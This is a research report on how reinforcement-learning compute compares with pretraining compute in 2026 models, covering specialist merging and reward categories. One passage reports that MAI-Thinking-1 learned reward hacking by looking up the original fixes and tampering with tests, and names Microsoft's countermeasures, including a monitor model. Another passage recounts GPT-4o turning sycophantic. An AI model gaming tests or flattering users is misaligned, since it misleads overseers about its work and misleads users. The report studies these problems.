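Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has also built its recent models on existing pretrained models. Baronio, Pan and colleagues wrote in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (March 2026) that Cognition had scaled up its infrastructure to "unlock two orders of magnitude more compute" than it had for SWE-1.5. An unfinished version of SWE-1.6, built on the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5, scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on a programming benchmark. The infrastructure allowed a hundredfold increase in compute, but the finished model may have used less.

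In September, Cognition released SWE-2, which starts from Moonshot's Kimi K3. Cognition writes in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that K3 "had already undergone extensive RL for agentic coding" and that its own reinforcement learning still added 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. Scores rose from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode, Cognition's test of coding ability, and from 21.5% to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests work at a command line.

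Just after K3's release, Nathan Lambert discussed the model with Brand in a July podcast, *Open models recap*. He guessed that Moonshot's post-training was a little rough because K3 was so much bigger than its predecessor, and that this would leave "a lot of performance" for others to extract. Cognition's gains fit that guess, though they could equally come from better tasks. The company tripled its number of training environments for SWE-2.

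SWE-2 therefore includes reinforcement learning by two companies, and neither has published how much compute it used. As a hypothetical example, if pretraining K3 took 100 units of compute, Moonshot's reinforcement learning took 20 and Cognition's took 10, the correct ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute for SWE-2 would be 30%. Cognition could accurately report 10% by counting only its own reinforcement learning, or about 8% by comparing that with all of Moonshot's training compute.

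Cognition calls even the finished K3 a "base model," which makes this problem easy to miss. The same uncertainty applies to Composer. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning on text and images together, so if Cursor started from the finished release, Composer includes some of Moonshot's reinforcement learning too.

### MAI-Thinking-1 and reasoning from scratch

Unlike the Microsoft team behind Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft AI, the company's in-house model group, did not train its model on reasoning from other models. *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, describes a model whose reinforcement learning began from a checkpoint that had never been trained on reasoning traces, the written working of reasoning models. The group used no synthetic text in pretraining and tried to filter out web pages written by AI. R1-Zero had also started without SFT, but its pretraining data contained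 many answers from OpenAI's models. A full account of MAI-Thinking-1's compute would therefore be the best available measure of how much is needed to teach a large model to reason.

The pretraining half of that account is nearly complete. The model has a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens, plus 3.55 trillion in mid-training:

6 × 35 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

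The run used about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at roughly 20% of a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That gives the chip time:

7.0 × 10²⁴ / (2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 × 3,600) ≈ 3.9 million GPU-hours

or about 20 days on the whole cluster.

Microsoft gives the size of its largest reinforcement learning job but not its duration. The job ran on 4,864 GB300 chips, a newer version of the GB200, with 4,096 generating attempts and 768 updating the model. If a GB300 counts as equal to a GB200, each day of the job took 3% as much chip time as all of pretraining, so it would have matched pretraining in 33 or 34 days. Microsoft describes runs of "many thousands of steps", so reinforcement learning quite possibly took tens of percent as much chip time as pretraining, but the chapter on reinforcement learning gives no total.

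The batch size allows a rough estimate of the ratio in FLOP. Each update covered 7,040 packed sequences, each of which could hold several short attempts. Microsoft limited attempts to about 8,000 tokens at first and doubled the limit in stages to 128,000. If the sequence length followed that limit, an update covered at most 58 million tokens at the start and 920 million at the end. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 1,000 steps would then use between 0.2% and 3.7% as much compute as pretraining. Matching pretraining would take about 27,000 steps with every sequence full at the longest limit.

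These limits count only the attempts that Microsoft trained on, not the others it generated and discarded. To reduce this waste, Microsoft had the model make 16 attempts at each problem and continue to the full 128 only if between 5% and 80% of those succeeded. If three in four problems fail this screening, the model generates 128 + 3 × 16 = 176 attempts for each problem that passes, compared with 512 if it made all 128 attempts at every problem. Microsoft also avoided most of the repeated reading that dominates some agent training. In tasks with many turns, it could reuse stored results for 97% to 98% of the text that the model had to reread.

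Even a complete figure for the last run would leave out earlier reinforcement learning. When a run collapsed, or when a better pretrained model became available, Microsoft collected about a million successful attempts from the old run, fine-tuned the new starting point on them, and resumed reinforcement learning. Microsoft calls this self-distillation, and used it to carry progress across several versions of the base model. The reasoning in the released model thus comes partly from runs on models that Microsoft never released. Counting those models would increase both the reinforcement learning and pretraining totals.

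Preparing the tasks also took compute. To build programming environments, Microsoft had a language model agent work through 4.87 million candidate changes to public code, of which 265,617 passed every check. The usual ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute excludes this work, as it excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data for pretraining.

### How developers merge specialists

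To build MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one for science and competitive programming, one for agent tasks, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' outputs and finished with a light round of reinforcement learning, mainly for safety and style. Other developers also train specialists but merge them with on-policy distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes this as the approach most leading laboratories settled on during the year.

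Labs train separate specialists because skills interfere with each other. A model that learns mathematics and then programming tends to lose some of its mathematical ability. Separate specialists avoid that, and different teams can train them at the same time.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) clearly describes the procedure. DeepSeek copies one base model for each domain, such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks or instruction following. It fine-tunes each copy on examples from its domain and then trains it further with GRPO. Next, a single student model attempts tasks from all the domains, and on-policy distillation moves its probabilities towards those of the specialists.

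*DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes on the model, puts the number of specialists at more than ten and writes the quantity to minimise as

L = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialist i)

Here wᵢ is the weight for each specialist, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the student gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, while the specialist gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is

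0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31

It is zero only when the student and the specialist agree. The largest penalties go to tokens that the student favours and the specialist would avoid, because the student's probabilities weight the sum.

DeepSeek computes this divergence over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Another method needs less computation because it uses only the token the student wrote. In the example, the student would receive ln(0.9 / 0.6) ≈ +0.41 for writing the first token and ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ −1.39 for the second. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, these average −0.31, which is the same divergence with the sign reversed, but any single result is noisy.

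*GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes a different use of the lower-compute version. Zhipu ran its reinforcement learning stages one after another on the same model, then used the final checkpoints of the earlier stages as teachers to restore skills that later stages had eroded. Each token's score comes from the gap between teacher and student, so one attempt per problem is enough, whereas GRPO needs a group of attempts.

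Under Liu and colleagues' counting method, distillation takes 12 FLOP per parameter per token when teacher and student are the same size, or 30 if ten such teachers process every attempt. DeepSeek probably uses only one teacher per attempt. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek sorts the attempts by teacher and loads each teacher's parameters when it needs them, which would make little sense if every teacher processed every attempt.

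The merging step therefore uses about as much compute per token as reinforcement learning, but it needs far fewer tokens, judging by Qwen's test on an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Ten specialists and one released model

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to pretrain a base model and 2 units of reinforcement learning on each of ten specialists. It then merges them into one student with 0.5 units of distillation. In general, with N specialists, the ratio of post-training to pretraining is

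(N × R + S) / P

where R is the compute for each specialist, S the compute for the student and P the compute for pretraining. Pretraining counts once, because all ten specialists start from the same base model. (The small amount for SFT hardly matters here.)

| What the developer counts | Compute | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| The student only | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| One specialist and the student | 2.5 | 2.5% |
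| All ten specialists and the student | 20.5 | 20.5% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 41. The gap is wider if the developer doesn't count distillation as reinforcement learning, because the student's reinforcement learning is then zero.

Suppose another developer puts the same 20 units into ten successive stages on a single model, as Zhipu did with fewer stages. All of that training directly adjusts the released model's parameters, so even the narrowest count gives 20%. The two developers have used almost the same compute, but a reader who saw only figures for the final training run would think the second had used 40 times as much as the first.

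The full count better measures how much compute developers use to make models reason, since the student could not have learned its skills without the specialists. It still has limits. Specialists may not all take the same amount of compute to train. Microsoft's run for science and competitive programming, for example, was the longest of its three. A developer can also use one set of specialists to teach several students, and adding all of the specialists' compute to each student's total would count it more than once.

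Moonshot divides the work further. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes on K3, lists nine specialists, each for one combination of domain and reasoning effort (how long the model thinks before it answers). Cognition trained SWE-2 at every effort level in a single run, so a narrow count would include all of that run's compute but exclude most of Moonshot's.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 using a form of distillation without a separate teacher. Hugging Face explains that the model sometimes received a hint about how to behave, and training then moved its probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint. There is no separate specialist whose training compute could be left out of the total, though running the model with the hint adds some compute.

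### The record for 2026

DeepSeek reported a ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute for V3.2, but for V4 it described only the post-training method, not the amount of compute. Its model card lists 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro, so pretraining took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times as much as V3's. To keep reinforcement learning above 10% of pretraining compute, DeepSeek would have had to nearly triple its reinforcement learning compute too.

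The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning across several domains and effort levels but doesn't give the compute used. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an analysis of Moonshot's report, says that agent training ran in 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines where the model can run code. If each sandbox held one attempt and K3's pretraining used as many tokens as K2.5's, agent training would have used about 2% as many FLOP as pretraining at an average of 10,000 tokens per attempt, and 11% at 50,000. Both assumptions are guesses, so the ratio can't be determined from the number of sandboxes.

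Less information is available about the other models. According to Hugging Face, Nvidia used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but Hugging Face gives no compute figures for them. Lambert and Brand discussed Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 in July, just after the company said that its next large model would have open weights, but they had no training figures either. The most useful number for Qwen is still the 17,920 GPU-hours from the 2025 test.

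| Model | Date (2026) | Information about scale | RL-to-pretraining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | February | 20 times the reinforcement learning of Composer 1 | Over 100% for all post-training, unit unknown |
| GLM-5 | February | Method only | Unknown |
| Composer 2 | March | Base model and number of regions | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April | More than ten specialists | Unknown |
| Composer 2.5 | May | Outside estimate of 85% of total compute | At most about 570%, lower if the 85% includes continued pretraining |
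| MAI-Thinking-1 | June | 4,864 chips in the largest job, no duration | Unknown, but 3% in GPU-hours for each day of that job |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | By July | More than ten specialists | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 | July | Nine specialists, 51 million sandboxes | Unknown |
| Qwen 3.8 | July (discussed) | None | Unknown |
| SWE-2 | September | Three times as many environments as its predecessor | Unknown |

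Both of the 2026 ratios are for coding models from one company, and another company supplied the base model for at least one of them, Composer 2.5. Among developers known to have pretrained their own models, DeepSeek is still the latest to state a ratio, giving "more than 10%" for V3.2 in December 2025.

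## How post-training divides between verifiable rewards and human preference

An RL-to-pretraining ratio counts all reinforcement learning together, regardless of the source of the reward. That made no difference for InstructGPT in 2022, because every reward came from a model that predicted people's choices. By 2024, as Lambert and Timbers note in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026), open developers had typically moved to SFT, DPO and RLVR, while closed developers still used many stages of RLHF.

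In the open reasoning models with usable figures, preference tuning takes a few percent of post-training compute at most. The clearest case is Olmo 3 Think, where RLVR took 99% of post-training GPU-hours outside the shared SFT stage, leaving at most about 1% for DPO. But not all of that 99% used verifiable rewards, because the Allen Institute for AI also included general chat prompts and had a language model grade the answers. This kind of grading makes it hard to say how the other 97% or so of post-training compute divides in most recent models.

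### Reward mixes in the published recipes

DeepSeek's step counts put an upper limit on the share of preference rewards in R1. Set against R1-Zero's whole run and R1's final stage, the 400 steps that used preference models come to at most

400 / (10,400 + 1,700) ≈ 3.3%

of the reinforcement learning steps. The true figure is lower, because R1 also went through a round of reasoning training whose length DeepSeek didn't give. DeepSeek kept the preference phase short because the model began to exploit the reward models when it trained on them for longer.

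DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, and its own DeepSeek-V3 model, rather than human raters, picked the better answer in each pair.

Alibaba's team used three kinds of reward in the final, general round of reinforcement learning for Qwen3. Fixed rules scored tasks such as following a format. An older Qwen model scored attempts against a reference answer where one existed. A reward model trained on human preference data scored everything else. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't give the number of training steps or attempts for any of the three, so human preference could account for almost any share of that round.

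Moonshot relied less on human judgement for Kimi K2. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, K2 wrote several answers and compared them in pairs against written criteria. The core criteria covered clarity, conversational ease and objectivity, while others banned particular habits, such as opening with praise for the user. Moonshot first trained K2 to grade answers using preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the grader on tasks with verifiable answers, so that better judgement there might carry over to subjective tasks. *Kimi K2* doesn't report how much compute went to the self-graded tasks or the verifiable ones.

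Microsoft AI kept its rewards more separate by dividing them among its three specialists. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, every problem for the science and competitive programming specialist came with a known answer or test cases. The agent specialist earned rewards for passing tests or bringing a database to the right state, and AI judges added scores for qualities such as how well it had understood the request. For the helpfulness and safety specialist, Microsoft combined automatic checks of simple constraints, such as a ten-word limit, with scores from AI judges applying rubrics and from a reward model trained only on human annotators' ratings.

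The compute for that third specialist would be an upper limit on how much Microsoft used for human preference before it merged the models, but Microsoft hasn't published that figure.

### How to count rubric rewards

With a rubric reward, a program applies fixed criteria without human input, as with a verifiable reward, but the criteria often concern taste or professional judgement, as human preferences do. Two rewards from *Thomson* show how widely rubric rewards vary. Thomson is a family of models for legal, tax and news work that Thomson Reuters built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

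For legal drafting, a language model scores each answer from 1 to 7 on four to six criteria and combines the scores in a geometric mean, so a low score on one criterion pulls down the overall score. The criteria cover the quality of the reasoning but not its correctness, because a grader without access to documents can't reliably judge whether a legal claim is true.

The factuality reward is much closer to verification, although a language model still judges what counts as support. A grader splits a research report into individual claims and compares each with the sources cited in its paragraph. A claim earns 1 if the source supports it, 0.5 if the support is partial, 0.1 if it has no supporting citation and 0 if the source contradicts it.

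Graders of both kinds are also inconsistent. A test suite should give the same result each time it runs on the same code, but a language model may score the same answer differently the second time. Suppose three answers are equally good and a grader gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Versions of GRPO that divide by the spread of the rewards turn these scores into about −1.2, 0 and +1.2, the same values they would produce from scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The update then pushes the model firmly towards an answer that is no better than the others. With an exact check, three equal answers would get the same score and have no effect.

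Thomson Reuters measured this problem before using a grader, by having it score the same answers repeatedly. It calculated a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR² = σ²_answers / σ²_grader

The ratio is the variance between the average scores of different answers to one prompt, divided by the variance when the grader rescores the same answer. At a ratio near 1, real differences between answers and the grader's inconsistency contribute about equally to the variation in scores. The team rejected graders whose scores were mostly noise. A high ratio doesn't show that a grader agrees with experts, so the team tested that separately.

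Because rubric rewards differ from both of the other kinds, they need a category of their own. A workable rule is to classify each attempt by what decides its score, whatever algorithm does the training:

| What decides the score | Category |
|---|---|
| Tests, exact matches, or a model that only compares the answer with a known one | Verifiable |
| A model trained on choices or ratings of answers, or those judgements themselves | Preference |
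| A language model that applies written criteria | Rubric |
| More than one of these | Mixed |

All the compute for an attempt, including generation, scoring and updating, then counts toward its category. Suppose a developer uses 50 units of compute on attempts scored only by tests, 20 on those scored only by rubrics, 5 on those scored only by a preference model, and 25 on agent tasks scored by both tests and a rubric. The verifiable share is between 50% and 75%, depending on how much of the agent compute counts as verifiable, and the preference share is 5%. Splitting those 25 units in proportion to the reward weights would give false precision, because each update uses both scores at once.

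Under this rule, K2's self-graded writing tasks count as rubric rewards, even though the grader compares answers in pairs. Microsoft's science problems count as verifiable even when an AI judge compares the final answer with the known one. Most of its helpfulness and safety training is mixed.

The compute count should include scoring because it can take as much compute as the training itself. Microsoft's reward model, built from the same base model as MAI-Thinking-1, processes a group of answers together. Answers later in the list get noisier scores, so Microsoft runs the reward model once for each answer and rotates the order each time. With k answers, the model processes every token k times, at 2 FLOP per parameter each time. For four answers, this takes 8 FLOP per parameter for each token scored, equal to the minimum for generating a token and training on it.

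### Thomson's compute by stage

The most direct published breakdown is in *Thomson*, from August 2026. It lists the number of chips, the duration and the assumed utilization for every stage, and it counts the chips that ran the graders separately. For the larger model, which has 397 billion parameters, these give:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Assumed utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 36,337 | 85% | 2.50 × 10²³ |
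| DPO, two stages | 1,002 | 66% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 13,312 | 35% | 3.8 × 10²² |
| Graders for stage 1 | 2,048 | 35% | 5.8 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 30,751 | 56% | 1.40 × 10²³ |
| Graders for stage 2 | 4,393 | 56% | 2.0 × 10²² |

The first reinforcement learning stage trained the model on single steps, such as writing a report from evidence already gathered. In the second, it carried out whole research tasks over many turns.

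DPO used 1.9% of the post-training GPU-hours, or 2.6% of the FLOP. The graders used 12.5% of the GPU-hours, and the rest of reinforcement learning used 85.6%. The graders' share was higher for the smaller, 35-billion-parameter model, at 21.5%, because Thomson Reuters reserved the same 32 chips for grading but used fewer to train the model.

Only the graders' 12.5% clearly belongs to one category. Thomson Reuters lists eight verifiable rewards, mostly checks on citations, tool use and exact answers, and about twice as many that need a language model. It doesn't say how many attempts each reward scored, so these counts don't show whether the 85.6% is largely rubric or largely mixed.

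DPO's share includes training on preferences that didn't come from people. The second DPO stage, which took 60% of the DPO GPU-hours, used pairs that didn't require anyone to choose between answers. For some pairs, the team preferred a stronger model's output to a weaker one's. For others, a simple rule rejected any answer written without a necessary search. A grader ranked the answers in the remaining pairs by factuality, and the team dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10. The table also leaves out the compute for generating and judging the pairs. Thomson Reuters notes that it could use a more compute-intensive judge here than during reinforcement learning.

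The GPU-hour figures are more reliable than the FLOP figures, which depend on estimates of utilization. Thomson Reuters measured utilization on the smaller model and applied the results to the larger one. The measurements varied by 16.5 percentage points either way for the first reinforcement learning stage and 19.3 for the second. It assigned the graders the same utilization as the chips that trained the model. Its 85% figure for continued pretraining is far above the roughly 20% that Microsoft achieved in pretraining on similar chips, and may reflect how often the chips were busy rather than how much arithmetic they did.

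The breakdown has larger problems as evidence about frontier developers. Thomson Reuters never used more than 368 chips at once. It started from Qwen models that had already been through Alibaba's post-training, so the table omits the reinforcement learning that taught them mathematics and programming. It also concentrated on legal research, where few answers can be checked automatically, and deliberately not on coding. For a developer training a coding agent from its own base model, verifiable rewards would probably make up a much larger share of post-training.

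DPO's low share of compute is the result most likely to hold elsewhere. Olmo 3 shows the same pattern, and the low share follows from the method itself, which generates nothing during training. We can infer little from this result about closed developers that still run RLHF as reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate every answer.

### Equal numbers of attempts take unequal time

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a Microsoft AI chart that is the best public clue to how compute divides between tasks in large runs. The chart covers a million attempts from one day of a production run.

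| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attempts each at instruction following, mathematics and science, and software engineering, and every attempt takes the median time:

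1,000 × 2 = 2,000 minutes

1,000 × 7 = 7,000 minutes

1,000 × 93 = 93,000 minutes

Software engineering takes 91% of the total time and instruction following takes 2%, although each has a third of the attempts. To spend as much time on instruction following as on software engineering, the developer would have to run 46,500 instruction-following attempts.

Instruction following is distinct from human preference, and Microsoft scores it with a combination of automatic checks, AI judges and its reward model. People mostly judge short answers to single questions, while the tasks with test suites include the longest in the table. As developers add more agent tasks, preference will therefore take a smaller share of compute, even if they collect as many human judgements and value them as much as before.

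However, time is only a rough guide to compute. A software engineering attempt has 249 turns, and the model waits for the result after each command. A competitive programming attempt has one turn, so the model may be generating for all 34 minutes. If the software engineering attempt spends two-thirds of its 93 minutes waiting, the model generates for 31 minutes, less than in competitive programming. The chips can work on other attempts during the wait, though the paused attempt may still take up memory.

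The medians also don't show how long the slowest attempts take, which can be a large part of the total time. They also leave out the updates, whose compute depends on tokens, not minutes. The chart supports the claim that agent tasks take far more resources per attempt than short answers, but it doesn't show that 91% of the time is 91% of the FLOP.

### Share of compute and influence on behaviour

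A reward with a small share of compute can still shape much of what users notice. Microsoft's method of merging its three specialists gives some evidence of this. In the fine-tuning data for the merged model, helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens. Science and programming made up 56% of the examples and 89% of the tokens, so an average example was about 26 times as long:

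(89 / 56) / (2 / 33) ≈ 26

SFT compute scales with the number of tokens, so a third of the examples took about 2% of the compute. Microsoft found that balancing the data by number of examples was important, and that the imbalance in tokens didn't hurt helpfulness or safety in practice. The final round of reinforcement learning also targeted safety and style, so the released model's behavior isn't due only to that 2%.

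Developers can also change a model's behaviour by changing the balance of rewards, without changing the amount of compute. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

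A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are

candid: 0.8 + 0.3w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer gets the higher reward once the weight w exceeds one-third. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore changes which answer training favors, but not how much compute it takes.

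OpenAI published neither the actual weights nor the compute used for the update. It had also changed the model's use of memory and added newer data, and it thought these changes might have contributed in combination. The case therefore can't show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings, or whether a small amount of compute was enough to cause it. It is still good evidence that a preference reward can affect a conspicuous trait in a widely used model, because OpenAI, which had access to the training records, identified the reward as a contributor.

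Microsoft designed its rewards so that a less important one couldn't outweigh a more important one. In an audit, its reward model gave a score of at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy. Under a simple weighted average, many of those answers could have earned a positive reward. Microsoft therefore gives the minimum reward to any answer that fails the safety check, whatever its other scores. For some other prompts, a secondary reward counts only when all the attempts tie on the primary one. Each reward's influence then depends on its priority, which has no fixed relation to the compute used to calculate the reward.

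Verifiable rewards can also teach unwanted behaviour. For its software engineering tasks, Microsoft took real bugs from public code repositories and rewarded the model when its fix passed tests it hadn't seen. *MAI-Thinking-1* reports that the model learned reward hacking, which means earning the reward in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. The model searched the internet and the repository's stored history for the original fix, and it tampered with the tests.

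Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history from each repository and restored the test files before grading. It also had a language model monitor the attempts and people review those the model flagged. Some ways to cheat are harder to prevent, such as altering the testing software so that it counts wrong results as equal to right ones. The code had passed the tests, but that didn't prove that the model had repaired the bug by itself.

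Microsoft doesn't say how often the model cheated or whether the released version still cheats, so the case can't show how much RLVR affected the final model's honesty. It also doesn't show that verifiable rewards are worse than the alternatives. In its helpfulness training, Microsoft found verifiable rewards less prone to reward hacking than rewards from models. But a developer can't assume that a large share of verifiable rewards in post-training affects only skill at mathematics and programming, and that preference rewards shape everything else.

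A better test compares a model before and after a stage whose compute is known, and *Thomson* includes one. Before training Thomson, the team changed the values of Qwen3.5-397B to produce a model called Snowdon. They first suppressed a chosen direction in the model's internal representations, which took 21 GPU-hours, and then ran DPO based on a written constitution, which took 189. All the later training for Thomson took 87,842 GPU-hours, more than 400 times as many as those two steps combined.

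| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |

The first 210 GPU-hours, about 0.2% of the total, raised the neutrality score on political questions by 34 points, and the next 87,842 raised it by 12. Scores on the other two tests fell after the brief value training, and the longer training raised them again. The team didn't publish separate scores for the two steps behind Snowdon, so DPO may have caused only part of the early changes. Later gains in neutrality were also harder because the score was already near its maximum.

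## How reliably outsiders can infer the split

Thomson Reuters published the chips, hours and estimated utilization for each stage of its training. Nobody has published the same for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, so outsiders have to infer the split from incomplete information. The largest source of confusion is what the total includes, since some figures cover the final training run of one model and others cover everything a company does with its chips.

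### One model or a whole company

The most dramatic figures are company-wide. In a November 2026 talk at Cornell University, Lambert showed a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute is split. The figures for the later quarters are projections or rough estimates.

| Workload | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |
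| Everything else | 28% | 38% |

Dividing 55 by 7 gives nearly 800%, well above even the 570% for Cursor's Composer 2.5, but this is not the RL-to-pretraining ratio of any model. The chart's categories also include the compute the two companies use to test ideas, train models they never release and serve customers.

Three months earlier, SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, had divided a leading laboratory's compute differently in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He put 50% in research (testing new architectures, data mixes, attention methods and training settings), 10% in development (the runs that produce actual models) and 40% in inference (running models for users).

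The two accounts agree on the totals. Pretraining and post-training add up to 62% in the chart, and research and development add up to 60% in Patel's account. For the details to agree as well, the chart's post-training category must include experiments. If all development takes 10% of compute, reinforcement learning in final training runs can't take more than 10%, and it must take less because pretraining needs some of that too. Serving customers hardly counts as post-training, so at least

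55 − 10 = 45

of the chart's 55 percentage points must be what Patel calls research.

This reading assigns nearly all research to post-training, yet Patel's examples, such as new architectures and attention methods, sound more like pretraining research. In the chart, pretraining experiments and final pretraining runs would together have to fit into 7%. SemiAnalysis may have classified general experiments as post-training, the laboratories may have shifted their research during the autumn, or the numbers may be rough. Growth in final runs alone is an unlikely explanation, because their share would have had to rise more than fivefold in a few months.

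The 2024 column also suggests that the category is broad. Its post-training figure is 7.5% of its pretraining figure (5 / 67), whereas Epoch AI estimates about 1% for a typical model of that period. The gap could come from experiments, including OpenAI's early work on o1.

Both accounts come from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement on the totals is not independent confirmation. In June 2025, the firm's Patel and AJ called laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning "generally small". If the chart uses the same definition, most of the rise came in the following six quarters.

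### What Patel said about Mythos

Patel also gave rare figures for a closed model, Anthropic's Mythos. He said its pretraining used less than 200 megawatts of computing capacity for about two months, and its reinforcement learning used "even less". According to an OpenAI memo, Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. The pretraining run would have used at most about 14% of that, roughly in line with Patel's 10% for development.

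This sounds like a statement that reinforcement learning used less compute than pretraining, but Patel limited it to power at a single site. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), suggested that the total compute was probably higher, he replied only that the stages were sequential. The compute depends on power multiplied by time. If pretraining used 200 megawatts for two months and reinforcement learning used 100, the ratio in chip time would be:

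| Duration of reinforcement learning at 100 megawatts | RL-to-pretraining ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% |
| 2 months | 50% |
| 4 months | 100% |
| 6 months | 150% |

Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread over several sites than pretraining, because the machines that generate attempts don't need to exchange data as often as those that update the model. Cursor used chips in three regions for Composer 2. A power limit at one site therefore doesn't limit the whole run, and Patel's remark is compatible with a ratio above or below 100%.

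He said Anthropic didn't put its whole computing fleet into one model because large clusters are hard to coordinate and to build in one place, and because generating more attempts doesn't necessarily improve reinforcement learning. He expected the line between research and training to blur as AI systems take over more of the research.

The choice of total makes a large difference in dollars. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If Patel's 10% applied to that quarter, all of Anthropic's final training runs, including pretraining, would have cost about $1 billion. A reader who mistook the chart's 55% for the share spent on reinforcement learning in final runs would put that stage alone at $5.5 billion.

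### Final runs in company accounts

Epoch AI provides better evidence that final runs are a small part of the total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of released models with their developers' spending on R&D compute. That spending includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, but not inference for customers.

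| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5. It and MiniMax disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released about a quarter later, because developers pay for training before a release. They then converted each model's estimated FLOP into dollars:

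cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization and price were both unknown, so the pretraining calculation was run 50,000 times with random values drawn mostly from assumed ranges of 15–35% for utilization and $1.50 to $3.00 for price.

The results are rough. The largest uncertainty in the MiniMax estimate was Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs made up 12.2% of MiniMax's spending, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is, if anything, too low, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them. Z.ai's 12.3% is probably too high, because its disclosed spending covers outside computing services but not research on its own hardware.

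These are also shares of spending, not FLOP. Chips are often idle during experiments while researchers fix failed jobs or wait between runs. Final runs keep the hardware busier, so their share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

Patel's figure has a different denominator. His 10% for development is a share of all compute, including inference. As a share of research and development alone, it is

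10 / (50 + 10) ≈ 17%

which lies between Z.ai and MiniMax. The general conclusion is therefore well supported, by two organisations using different evidence. At these companies, experiments and other preparation cost several times as much as the final runs.

The study doesn't divide the final runs between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A split in dollars would also depend on the utilization assumed for reinforcement learning, which is 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints are 10% and about 3%, so the same number of operations would cost roughly three times as much under the second range. That difference matters little when reinforcement learning is 1% of the FLOP, but it could determine which stage was more expensive if the two stages were close.

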